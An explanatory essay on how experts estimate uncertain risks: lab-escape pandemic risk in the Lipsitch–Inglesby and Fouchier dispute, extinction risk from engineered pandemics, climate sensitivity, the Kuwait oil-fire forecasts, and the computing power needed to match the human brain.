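*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker catches a virus, the chance that the infection then spreads around the world, and the number of people it would kill. The infection rate came from US laboratories that handle select agents, the dangerous pathogens and toxins on a federal list. At biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, these laboratories had four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2 percent per laboratory per year.

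Lipsitch and Inglesby used a 5 to 60 percent chance of global spread, the range from several models. That gives each laboratory a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance per year of starting a pandemic. Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 percent of the world's population. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the new virus would kill 1 to 60 percent of those infected. The upper figure is close to the death rate among known human cases of H5N1. The result was 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

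They gave the lowest death toll of such a pandemic as 2 million, which looks like a slip. If 24 percent of 7 billion people catch a virus that kills 1 percent of those it infects, about 17 million die, and their figure of 2,000 expected deaths requires a toll of about that size. The final range is therefore about right.

Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons why it could be too high or too low. It could be too high, for example, because the virus might not spread between people as it does between ferrets, or might kill fewer than 1 percent of the people it infects. It could be too low because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety levels, which makes the infection rate at level 3 look lower than it was. The range is therefore an estimate, and its low end is not a lower bound. But Lipsitch and Inglesby were arguing for a pause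 until impartial experts had assessed the risk, so they needed to show only that the risk was too large to dismiss.

The virologist Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, replied that they had ignored the safeguards in laboratories like his at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam. None of the US infections involved a virus, so he put the rate of viral infections at less than one in 70,000 worker-years. He then reduced this rate for each safeguard in turn. The table converts both calculations to one laboratory with ten workers, the number who had access to his.

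| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Factor between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections per year in an ordinary laboratory | 1 in 500 | 1 in 7,000 | 14 |
| Airtight cabinets, protective equipment, trained staff working in pairs | no change | divide by 10 | 10 |
| Vaccination of staff | no change | multiply by 0.35 | 3 |
| Antiviral drug after an exposure | no change | multiply by 0.2 | 5 |
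| Chance that an infection spreads | 5 to 60% | 5 to 60% | 1 |
| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | no change | divide by 100 | 100 |
| Quarantine | no change | divide by 100 | 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | no change | divide by 2 | 2 |
| Yearly chance of an infection that spreads | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion | 40 million |

Fouchier expected less than one infection in a million years at his laboratory, and less than one infection that spreads to others in 33 billion years. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, quotes a summary that gives 33 billion years as the time between pandemics. Fouchier wrote only of "onward transmission", but he started from Lipsitch and Inglesby's 5 to 60 percent chance of global spread, so the two results are comparable.

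The different ways of counting past infections explain only a factor of 14 of the gap. Leaving out bacteria and fungi accounts for a factor of 4. The rest is because the average laboratory in the US records had 34 people with access, while Fouchier's had ten. The vaccine and the drug contribute another factor of 14, based on studies of how well they prevent flu. The remaining factor of 200,000 is the product of 10, 100, 100 and 2. Fouchier had reasons for each of these numbers, such as the hundred or so contacts an adult has in five days, but he derived none of them from counts of laboratory infections.

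Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation also relies on inputs that nobody has measured. The chance of spread comes from models, and no one can know how deadly a new strain will be. The infection rate is based on only four events, so by chance alone it could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.5 percent. They also gave a second rate, from laboratories of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, where three infections in 634,500 hours of work equal about 1 percent per full-time worker per year. For ten full-time workers, that rate would widen the gap between their estimate and Fouchier's to a factor of about 2 billion.

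### Safeguards that fail together

Fouchier's multiplication is valid only if each safeguard works as well when the others have failed as it does on average. But the drug and the quarantine both depend on someone noticing the exposure. If laboratory staff notice every exposure, the two together cut the chance of an infection that spreads by a factor of 500. If staff miss one exposure in ten, the reduction is only about tenfold, and a better drug or stricter quarantine would hardly increase it, because neither safeguard does anything in the cases staff miss.

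Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, made the same objection with evidence from past accidents. They quoted a review which found that most laboratory infections have no identified direct cause, so assuming that only one exposure in ten is missed may be optimistic. They also cited three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in which staff took dangerous material out of high containment because they wrongly believed it was harmless or free of a dangerous flu virus. The first laboratory's precautions cannot protect people in the laboratory that receives such material.

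They called the factor of 10 and the quarantine factor of 100 arbitrary. They estimated from clinical data that a vaccinated worker who receives the drug promptly is 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times. They also argued that reducing the infection rate again for vaccines and prompt treatment counts the protection twice, because many workers in the US records had already received them.

They objected on statistical grounds that observing no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years does not show that the rate is below one in 2,044. The formula for natural extinction, with ε at 5 percent, gives an upper bound of 0.15 percent per laboratory-year, not much below the 0.2 percent that Fouchier was trying to correct. Even this bound is too low, because some of the 2,044 laboratory-years must come from laboratories that handled no viruses.

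If Fouchier is right that his viruses would spread poorly between people, the research has smaller benefits as well as lower risks. Its purpose was to learn which changes in natural flu viruses signal a possible pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby suppose that one in four ferret-adapted strains is dangerous to people. Their risk estimate would then fall to a quarter of its original value, which is still very high. But if health officials used the results to identify threatening viruses, three out of four of the viruses they identified would be harmless.

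*Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time* (Klotz, 2015) shows how much the estimated risk depends on the chance of spread. The critic Lynn Klotz accepted Fouchier's rate of one infection in a million years and applied it to each of 30 laboratories for ten years, with a 10 percent chance that an infection becomes a pandemic. The chance of a pandemic is then 3 in 100,000, which at 140 million deaths gives 4,200 expected deaths.

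Fouchier answered in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”* that only slightly more than a handful of laboratories did such work, that Klotz had given no reason for rejecting Fouchier's much lower estimate of the chance of spread, and that the CDC incidents had infected nobody. He conceded that his factor of 10 needed further analysis, that some flu subtypes have no readily available vaccine, and that biosafety measures cannot stop someone from deliberately removing a virus. With six laboratories, Klotz's method still gives 840 expected deaths.

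Neither side said what level of risk would be acceptable. If the limit is one expected death per laboratory-year, even Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure is 2,000 times too high. Fouchier's highest probability, once in 33 billion years, combined with Lipsitch and Inglesby's worst death toll, gives about 0.04 expected deaths a year, 24 times below the limit. If either of his two factors of 100 is really 1, the risk exceeds the limit. With a virus this deadly, even a probability this low keeps the risk below the limit only if both factors are roughly right.

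### Recorded infections and escapes

The US records have grown since 2015. The Scientist's *Dude, Where's My SARS?* reports that the 11 infections from 2004 to 2010, ten bacterial and one fungal, killed nobody and spread to nobody else. In 2023 laboratories sent the Federal Select Agent Program 215 reports of possible releases, and one worker fell ill. The programme's figures for 2024 are 273 reports and no illnesses. It had 230 registered institutions in 2024. If it had about as many in 2023, the rate was one illness in about 460 institution-years, which is again 0.2 percent. By chance, though, there could easily have been no illnesses or three.

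These figures support Lipsitch and Inglesby's infection rate for select agents in general, but they are poor evidence about a flu virus that spreads through the air. They also provide no test of the chance of global spread, because most of the known infections were bacterial.

Viruses have infected laboratory workers in other countries. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* lists six escapes of the SARS virus in the early 2000s: one in Singapore, one in Taiwan and four from a single laboratory in China. The Taiwanese escape was from a laboratory at the highest containment level. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) found reports of 309 infected people, eight of whom died. Published reports up to 2024 describe 712 infections, 276 of them in research laboratories and 227 in clinical ones.

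Worldwide counts of laboratory infections can't be used to calculate an infection rate, because nobody knows how many laboratories they cover. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* estimates that there are several thousand biosafety level 3 laboratories, with 1,362 in the United States in 2008. The counts are also incomplete. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* explains that reviews of accidents draw on cases that laboratories chose to report.

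Fouchier relied on a different record, writing that ten years of flu transmission studies had produced no known infections and that a century of flu research had produced no recorded releases. If six laboratories did the transmission studies for all ten years, they worked 60 laboratory-years without a known infection, which rules out only infection rates above about 5 percent per laboratory per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure of 0.2 percent is far below that, so the record does not contradict it. Showing that the rate is no higher than one in a million would take about 3 million laboratory-years without an infection.

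The one disputed case in the longer record is the flu epidemic of 1977, which some researchers think a laboratory accident started. Fouchier replied that nobody knows what happened, that containment was limited at the time, and that researchers were then testing flu strains on people. If research of any kind did start the epidemic, the century-long record includes one global outbreak instead of no releases.

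### The animal disease laboratory in Kansas

Official assessors ran into similar problems with the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility (NBAF) in Manhattan, Kansas, which the US Department of Homeland Security planned for research on dangerous animal diseases. The main worry was foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious infection of cattle and pigs. The department's first assessment, in 2010, implied a 70 percent chance that an escape would cause an outbreak during the laboratory's 50-year life. Congress had required a review of the assessment by a National Academy of Sciences committee, which was "sharply critical", according to KCUR's *Committee Blasts Department Of Homeland Security Risk Assessment Report* (2010).

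The department's 2012 update analysed 142 events that could release the virus and put their combined probability at about 0.11 percent over 50 years, or 1 in 46,000 a year, according to the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012). The earlier figure corresponds to about 2.4 percent a year, so the estimated yearly risk had fallen by a factor of about 1,100 in two years. KMAN's *NBAF assessment* (2012) reports that supporters credited design improvements.

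Better design can remove a lot of risk, but the new design could remove 99.9 percent of it only by closing almost every route by which the virus could escape. Staff mistakes are hard to prevent. Ron Trewyn, a vice president of Kansas State University, told KBIA (2012) that the risk was only 0.008 percent without tornadoes and earthquakes. If that figure also covers 50 years, all other causes combined, including human error, would release the virus about once in 600,000 years. Yet procedural errors by staff caused 69 percent of incidents in the worldwide reports from 2000 to 2021.

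The National Research Council, the National Academies' research arm, called the update a "substantial improvement" but found that it inadequately described the risks, according to Lab Manager's *DHS Report on Risks of Proposed Kansas Biocontainment Lab Still Technically Inadequate*. KCUR lists "not trustworthy" among the conclusions committee members gave reporters, and reports that they considered the assessment inadequate for decisions about safety. The National Academies also warned that the department had put off parts of its emergency planning, so it might not have considered some important risks.

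The committee did not say whether the laboratory was safe enough to build, which its chair, Greg Baecher, called a policy decision about how much risk is acceptable. Anyone making that decision would still have needed a better estimate of the probability of an outbreak. Officials expected an outbreak to cost 9 to 50 billion dollars, so the expected loss over 50 years is 6 to 35 billion dollars if the probability is 70 percent, but only 10 to 55 million dollars if it is 0.11 percent.

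### From pandemics to human extinction

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) asked how likely an engineered pandemic is to cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. No such event has happened, so they tried three methods of estimating the probability.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie took the first figure from an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. The median answers were a 2 percent chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100 and a 0.05 percent chance from a natural one. The estimate for natural pandemics is consistent with the upper bound on extinction from all natural causes, about 0.1 percent a century, inferred from humanity's survival so far. There is no comparable check on the estimate for engineered pandemics, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie described the survey answers as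 probably "highly subjective and unreliable".

For their second method, Millett and Snyder-Beattie started from a report by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which estimated a 0.002 to 0.1 percent chance per year that accidents in US research on potential pandemic pathogens would cause a global pandemic. At Fouchier's highest rate, it would take some 700,000 laboratories to produce even the low end of that range. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled Gryphon's estimate to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to include other countries. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential catastrophe.

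The third method extrapolates from past attacks and wars. In a power law, the chance of an event with at least x deaths falls in proportion to x raised to some negative power, −α. For chemical and biological terrorism α is about 0.5, so an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. At one attack a year, the yearly chance of one with more than 5 billion deaths is

(5 × 10⁹)^(−0.5) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵

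Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that a tenth of such attacks would lead to extinction. For wars, α is 0.41, so about one war in 10,000 would be that deadly. They assumed that a new war starts every two years, that biological weapons cause a tenth of these extreme cases, and that a tenth of those lead to extinction.

| Method | Yearly risk of extinction or permanent collapse |
|---|---|
| Survey | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
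| Pandemics from research | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Power law, terrorism | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Power law, war | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of about 14,000. The calculated figures are closer to one another than to the survey's, but each includes a guess about how likely a terrible pandemic is to cause extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie called the figure of 1 in 10,000 "somewhat arbitrary" and "excessively conservative". Some evidence suggests that enormous losses are possible. Several Native American peoples lost more than 85 percent of their population after European diseases arrived, and one lost 98 percent.

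Killing everyone is much harder. Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that the disease would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and escape countermeasures. Someone who thinks each of these has a 1 in 100 chance, given the others, would replace 1 in 10,000 with 1 in 1,000,000. The estimate of 1 in 10,000 is therefore not a lower bound, even though the numbers before it come from a detailed study.

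The power laws carry a similar risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's example of a large terrorist attack had somewhat over a thousand casualties, and they extrapolated to events roughly a million times larger. If α for terrorism were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the result would be one-ninth as large. They called this method "naive" themselves and warned that all their estimates could be off by many orders of magnitude.

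They nevertheless argued, as Ord and colleagues had about colliders, that doubt about a very low risk estimate tends to raise the estimate. They also considered the main source of future risk to be technology that lets many more people build advanced biological weapons, and the historical models leave this out.

They concluded that spending on these extreme risks can do more good per dollar than spending on smaller biological threats, even with their lowest estimates. Much of that advantage comes from counting future generations. If only the 7 billion people then alive are counted, expected deaths range from about 110 to 1.5 million a year, and the spending could do more or less good than other health spending. Someone who counts a vast number of future lives can accept much rougher estimates, but the decision then depends on that ethical judgement and on how much the spending would reduce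 the risk.

### US policy since 2025

Since 2025, US policy has moved towards banning the disputed research. Executive Order 14292 targeted "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that give a pathogen harmful new properties. In 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, began terminating or suspending such projects (NIH, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). In July 2026, the White House approved a lasting policy that replaced rules from 2024.

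The new policy bars federal funding for seven categories of research. They include work that may make a pathogen more transmissible or better at evading the human immune system, according to the Chinese news report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026). Researchers and universities must identify any work that could seriously harm people or agriculture and assess its risks and benefits before applying for funding. An independent committee reviews projects that may fall under the ban, and violators can lose federal life science funding for up to five years. Extending the policy to privately funded research would require a new law. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026, according to *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (Infection Control Today, 2026).

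The government's stated reason for the ban does not include any of the disputed numbers. The United States Government (2026) wrote that there are "clear cases" in which the possible benefits of research do not outweigh its possible risks, and that nobody should do such research anywhere. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the policy as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on the consequences of the research. Officials can ban a category without estimating the risk of each experiment, but they must then decide which experiments belong in it.

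Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter rules, told reporters that the policy could be too lax or too strict. 虎嗅网 reports that 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 remain on hold and that about half of them concern tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so the calculation Lipsitch and Inglesby made for flu would give most tuberculosis projects a far lower chance of starting a pandemic.

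## How much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide causes

Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth's surface would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. This also seems hard to estimate, but climate scientists agree far more closely than the experts on flu research did. The best-known estimates, from 1896 to today, all lie between 1.5 and 6°C.

### A calculation that fits on a page

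Carbon dioxide absorbs part of the heat that the Earth radiates towards space. Doubling it reduces the heat loss by about 3.7 watts per square metre, and the planet then warms until it radiates those 3.7 watts again. In climate models where only the temperature may change, each degree of warming raises the radiation by about 3.3 watts per square metre, so the warming is

ΔT₀ = 3.7 / 3.3 ≈ 1.1°C

Slightly different inputs give 1.2°C, the figure used in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (Roe and Baker, 2007). Hardly anyone disputes this part.

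Warming also changes other things that affect the heat balance. These effects are called feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas. Snow and ice melt, and the darker ground and water beneath them absorb more sunlight. Clouds change too. If f is the share of the final warming ΔT that comes from feedbacks, then ΔT = ΔT₀ + fΔT, or

ΔT = ΔT₀ / (1 − f)

| f | Warming from a doubling |
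|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2°C |
| 0.35 | 1.8°C |
| 0.5 | 2.4°C |
| 0.65 | 3.4°C |
| 0.8 | 6.0°C |
| 0.9 | 12°C |

If f is 0.65, lowering it by 0.15 reduces the warming by 1.0°C, but raising it by 0.15 adds 2.6°C. This asymmetry is why scientists could rule out very low sensitivities long before very high ones. Roe and Baker give a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13 as typical of climate models. If the errors in f follow a normal distribution, the chance of warming below 1.5°C is about 0.03 percent, while the chance of warming above 4.5°C is 26 percent.

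The individual feedbacks also support the low end. Roe and Baker cite two surveys of climate models that put the contribution of water vapour to f, combined with a related change in how temperature falls with height, at 0.31 and 0.42. That alone would bring the warming to 1.7 or 2.1°C. Clouds could counteract some of this, so it is not a strict lower bound. But for the total to fall below 1.5°C, clouds would have to cancel the whole effect of melting snow and ice and a third to a half of the effect of water vapour. In both surveys, clouds on average increased the warming, and their effect would have to be at least 3.5 standard deviations below that average to cancel this much. The spread among models may understate the real uncertainty, though, since different models can contain the same errors.

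Roe and Baker also argued that better knowledge of the feedbacks would hardly narrow the range. The chance of warming between 4.5 and 8°C does stay between 14 and 20 percent as the standard deviation of f falls from 0.30 to 0.10. Hannart (2009) objected that, under the same assumptions, uncertainty in the sensitivity shrinks almost in proportion to uncertainty in the feedbacks. The formula supports this objection. Halving the standard deviation from 0.13 to 0.065 narrows the middle two thirds of the distribution from 2.5–5.3°C to 2.9–4.2°C and cuts the chance of more than 4.5°C from 26 to 10 percent.

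### How the range narrowed

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated by hand that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 5 to 6°C of warming. In 1979 an American panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C but did not say how likely the true value was to lie outside it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the science for the world's governments, gave the same range in 2013, with at least a 66 percent chance that the true value lay within it. In 2020 *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, by Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, narrowed the range considerably, and the IPCC's 2021 assessment reached a similar result.

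| Estimate | Warming from a doubling | Implied f |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhenius, 1896 | 5 to 6°C | 0.76 to 0.80 |
| Charney panel, 1979 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | 0.20 to 0.73 |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2 to 4.5°C | 0.40 to 0.73 |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | 0.20 to 0.73 |
| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | 2.6 to 3.9°C | 0.54 to 0.69 |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5 to 4°C | 0.52 to 0.70 |

Most of the progress since 1979 has been in raising the low end of the estimated range. Sherwood and colleagues combined evidence from studies of the individual feedbacks, the warming since the 19th century, and the climates of the distant past. All three are hard to reconcile with a sensitivity below 2°C.

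The best evidence against values above 4.5°C comes from the last ice age. If the climate were that sensitive, the low carbon dioxide and large ice sheets of the time should have made the Earth colder than it was. The warming since the 19th century is weaker evidence against high values, because in models it can be modest even when sensitivity is high.

Sherwood and colleagues judged their three kinds of evidence to be largely independent, which makes the agreement between them more reassuring. But they used climate models to interpret all three, so an error in the models could affect every one. When they tested other assumptions, the 66 percent range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5°C. Their measure of sensitivity is based on the first 150 years after a sudden rise in carbon dioxide, so it leaves out most of the effect of slow changes such as shrinking ice sheets.

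### Which decisions the range can settle

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments set out to keep warming well below 2°C. If S is the climate sensitivity, and the air held 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide before industrialisation, a concentration of C eventually causes a warming of

ΔT = S × log₂(C / 280)

Even the Charney panel's lowest value, 1.5°C per doubling, implies 2.4°C of warming if carbon dioxide triples. A value of 2.6°C per doubling implies 4.1°C. The lower bound is therefore enough to show that unlimited emissions would push warming past the 2°C limit. Sherwood and colleagues also find it extremely unlikely that the sensitivity is low enough to keep warming near 2°C if emissions stay high.

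The same range is far too wide to determine how much more carbon dioxide people can emit without committing the planet to 2°C of warming. If the sensitivity is 1.5°C, the concentration could rise to about 706 parts per million. If it is 4.5°C, the limit is 381, and the air already holds more than 420. Even with the narrower range from Sherwood and colleagues, the limit could be anywhere from about 400 to 477. These figures leave out other greenhouse gases and the cooling effect of air pollution, but they show that setting an emissions budget requires a much more precise estimate than deciding to cut emissions.

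### How past projections turned out

Nobody has measured the Earth's eventual warming after a doubling of carbon dioxide, but some projections of warming are now old enough to check. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with temperatures measured up to 2017, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*. They counted a projection as consistent with the measurements if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. Ten of the 17 were consistent, four projected too much warming and three projected too little.

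A projection can fail because the model is wrong or because people emit more or less than the modellers assumed. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues also compared projected and measured warming per unit of extra heating. By that measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with the measurements. For example, the middle scenario that the NASA climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988 overestimated the warming by about 54 percent, but the heating in that scenario grew 27 percent faster than it did in reality. Corrected for this, the projection is consistent with the measurements.

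Some of the early successes were partly luck. Several models from the 1970s ignored the delay in warming that the oceans cause, so they produced too much warming for a given amount of heating. They also left out every influence on the climate except carbon dioxide, which made the heating too small and offset the first error.

The 17 projections are not all independent tests, since three come from Hansen's 1988 model and two from a 1981 paper. They are good evidence that the models were not badly wrong about warming over a few decades, but weaker evidence about the upper end of the sensitivity range, because much of the extra warming from a high sensitivity would come later.

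Newer models have not settled the upper end. Before the IPCC's 2021 assessment, the climate science blog RealClimate compared the latest generation with observations and found an "excessive spread in climate sensitivity". It suggested that official projections exclude models whose sensitivity lies outside the range supported by other evidence.

### When the worst outcomes dominate the expected loss

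An economist who compares the cost of cutting emissions with the damage from warming also has to consider values outside the likely range, because an unlikely outcome can be bad enough to account for most of the expected loss. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that this could be true of climate change.

Weitzman used 22 studies to put the chance of a climate sensitivity above 7°C at 5 percent and the chance of one above 10°C at 1 percent. He then added 0.067 to the feedback factor f for the greenhouse gases that warming would release from thawing soils and other natural stores. Because f was already close to 1, this small addition raised 7°C to 11.5°C and 10°C to 22.6°C. He rounded the results to what he called "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates" of a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C and a 1 percent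 chance of more than 20°C.

They now look too high. Sherwood and colleagues estimate a 5 percent chance that the sensitivity exceeds 4.7°C. Under other assumptions, that threshold rises to at most 5.7°C. Adding 0.067 to f raises these figures to 6.4 and 8.4°C, not 11.5°C.

Weitzman's main result, his "dismal theorem", does not depend on these numbers. If the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution with a known spread, disastrous outcomes are so rare that they add little to the expected loss. But people have to estimate the spread from limited data, and allowing for errors in that estimate turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, the heavy-tailed curve that Bailey found in scientific measurements.

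Economists also assume that an extra dollar matters more to people who have less. In Weitzman's main example, a dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved. As outcomes get worse, the value of a dollar rises faster than the probability of those outcomes falls. The expected value of one extra dollar in the future is then infinite, so people today should be willing to give up almost anything to provide that dollar.

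Weitzman did not take the infinity literally, and removed it by assuming a minimum level of consumption, which he tied to how much people would pay to reduce the risk of losing civilisation. The minimum is about 1 percent of today's consumption if they value civilisation at 100 times that consumption, and about 0.1 percent if they value it at 1,000 times. The expected loss is then finite but depends heavily on that minimum, which nobody knows. He argued that assuming an upper limit on warming would not solve the problem, because nobody knows how much damage extreme warming would do. An analysis that ignores the worst outcomes has hidden precision, since its answer depends on where the analyst sets the cutoff.

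### Nordhaus's reply

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, the economist Nordhaus (2009) replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, explained these conditions with a simpler model. In that model, the result depends on whether the probability of a disaster falls faster than its harm grows, so a heavy tail alone is not enough. In Weitzman's example, a tenfold drop in consumption makes an extra dollar 100 times as valuable. If each further tenfold drop is more than 100 times rarer, the expected value of the dollar is finite.

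To see how quickly disasters become rarer as they get worse, Nordhaus examined ten-year changes in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by at least 15 percent in 11 percent of the periods, and by more than half in 1.1 percent. On the curve that fits all these disasters, a further tenfold drop is about 17,000 times rarer, far above the limit of 100.

For falls of more than 70 percent, however, the factor is only about 230, and one standard error either way gives a range from about 40 to 1,300. Nordhaus's formula makes the margin look ten times wider because it treats the measured exponent as the exponent of the probability density, but the exponent describes the cumulative distribution. In addition, most disasters in his data were wars or economic crises in single countries, so they provide limited evidence about a global catastrophe.

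Nordhaus's other objections do not depend on these data. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should spend 10 trillion dollars to deflect an asteroid that could cause it, however small the chance of an impact, which he considered unrealistic. He also pointed out that the theorem does not include policies. If no policy can prevent the worst outcomes, they are equally bad whatever people do and so cannot affect the choice of policy.

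Nordhaus also faulted Weitzman's temperature figures, because averaging the upper limits of many studies gives a study with little data as much influence as a much better one. He instead derived an upper bound from ice cores, which show that temperature and carbon dioxide rose and fell together over the past 400,000 years. Warming also releases carbon dioxide, so attributing the whole relationship to carbon dioxide's effect on temperature overestimates the sensitivity. He used this overestimate, about 12°C, as an upper bound. The bound is loose, but its main error is known to make it too high.

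Nordhaus and Weitzman were closer than their dispute suggests. Nordhaus found no proof that the expected loss from climate change grows without limit, but agreed that extreme outcomes can strongly affect the best policy. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to their mathematical form. Even on Nordhaus's view, a well-supported likely range for the warming does not set an upper limit on the expected damage.

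### The smoke from Kuwait's oil fires

Climate scientists made a much less successful forecast during the Gulf War. On 22 January 1991, as the first Kuwaiti oil wells burned, the astronomer Carl Sagan warned on American television that the effects would resemble those of the 1815 Tambora eruption, which brought a "year without a summer" and crop failures to North America and western Europe. Sagan thought South Asia was in particular danger, and perhaps much of the Northern Hemisphere, as Zimmer (1992) recounts in Discover.

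Sagan and the atmospheric scientists Richard Turco and Paul Crutzen based their warning on their earlier work on nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from a nuclear war might cause. Black smoke absorbs sunlight, warms and rises further. Turco calculated that a significant amount of the Kuwaiti smoke might climb to just below the stratosphere, the layer of air above the rain clouds. Rain would eventually remove it, but the fires might burn for years and keep replacing it. The smoke would spread over the whole hemisphere. It could cool Tibet and thereby shut off the Asian monsoon, on which hundreds of millions of people depend for their crops.

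Hobbs and Radke report in *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires* that research flights in May and June 1991 never found the smoke above 6 kilometres, even after it had travelled 1,600 kilometres. That was well below the stratosphere, which began at about 13 kilometres. The midday sun heated the smoke and lifted some of it, but stable layers of air kept it low, where clouds and rain removed it within days.

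Turco overestimated the smoke's height by only about a factor of two, but height strongly affects how long smoke stays in the air. The fires released about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day, so about 17,000 tonnes would be in the air at any time if soot lasted five days, and 340,000 tonnes if it lasted 100 days.

Other errors also exaggerated the danger. Hobbs and Radke measured only about a twentieth as much soot as some worst-case forecasts had assumed. According to Zimmer, the soot was also about half as dark as expected and mixed with water instead of repelling it. These errors were connected, because paler smoke absorbs less sunlight and rises less, so it stays low enough for rain to wash it out. Firefighters put out the last well in November 1991, much sooner than early estimates, which ran up to three years.

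The regional effects were severe. In the thickest parts of the plume, the smoke absorbed 75 to 80 percent of the sunlight, and Bahrain had its coldest May on record. Smoke at times reached the North Atlantic (Torres, Bhartia and Larko, 2014, *Space View of the 1991 Gulf War Kuwaiti Oil Fires*). But the monsoon did not fail, and Hobbs and Radke judged the global effects insignificant.

Other scientists had made more accurate predictions. Richard Small, at a Californian research company, had used lower estimates of the amount of smoke and correctly predicted that most of it would rise only about 3 kilometres. British and German teams had forecast local cooling without harm to the monsoon.

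The fires also partly tested the nuclear winter calculations, which had assumed that 3 to 10 percent of burning petroleum turns into soot. Hobbs and Radke measured 0.3 to 0.6 percent in the combined plumes, and 1.6 and 2.8 percent over two pools of burning oil, which they considered more like the oil fires of a nuclear war. The assumed amounts of soot may therefore be too high. The fires are a weaker test of how high smoke would rise, because that depends on the heat of the fires and the stability of the air, and the Kuwait fires were not intense enough to push smoke through the stable layers above them.

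## How much computing power human-level AI needs

Forecasters can't measure how much computing power a human-level AI needs until someone has built one, whereas climate scientists could narrow their range by measuring the Earth. Forecasters have therefore based their estimates on the brain, the one working example of human-level intelligence. They count computation in floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers.

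In 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy, which was deciding how much to spend on AI risks and how soon, published two reports on how much computing power human-level AI needs. One estimates how many operations per second would match the brain. The other builds on that estimate to work out how many operations training a human-level AI would take, and when someone could afford them.

### The brain's operations per second

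*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) relies most on counting the signals between nerve cells. These cells pass signals through 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ junctions called synapses, each handling 0.1 to 1 signal a second on average, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

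This range spans four orders of magnitude, and its upper end is still not a strict bound. Some neuroscientists think chemical processes inside the cells also matter, and modelling those could take far more than 100 operations per signal.

Carlsmith also scaled up from computer models of parts of the brain, considered how much information the brain's cells can exchange, and derived a limit from the brain's energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts. At body temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. This limit is firm, but it limits the number of operations per second only if each operation erases at least one bit.

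After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith concluded in *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain* that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough, given the right software. He put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at less than 10 percent.

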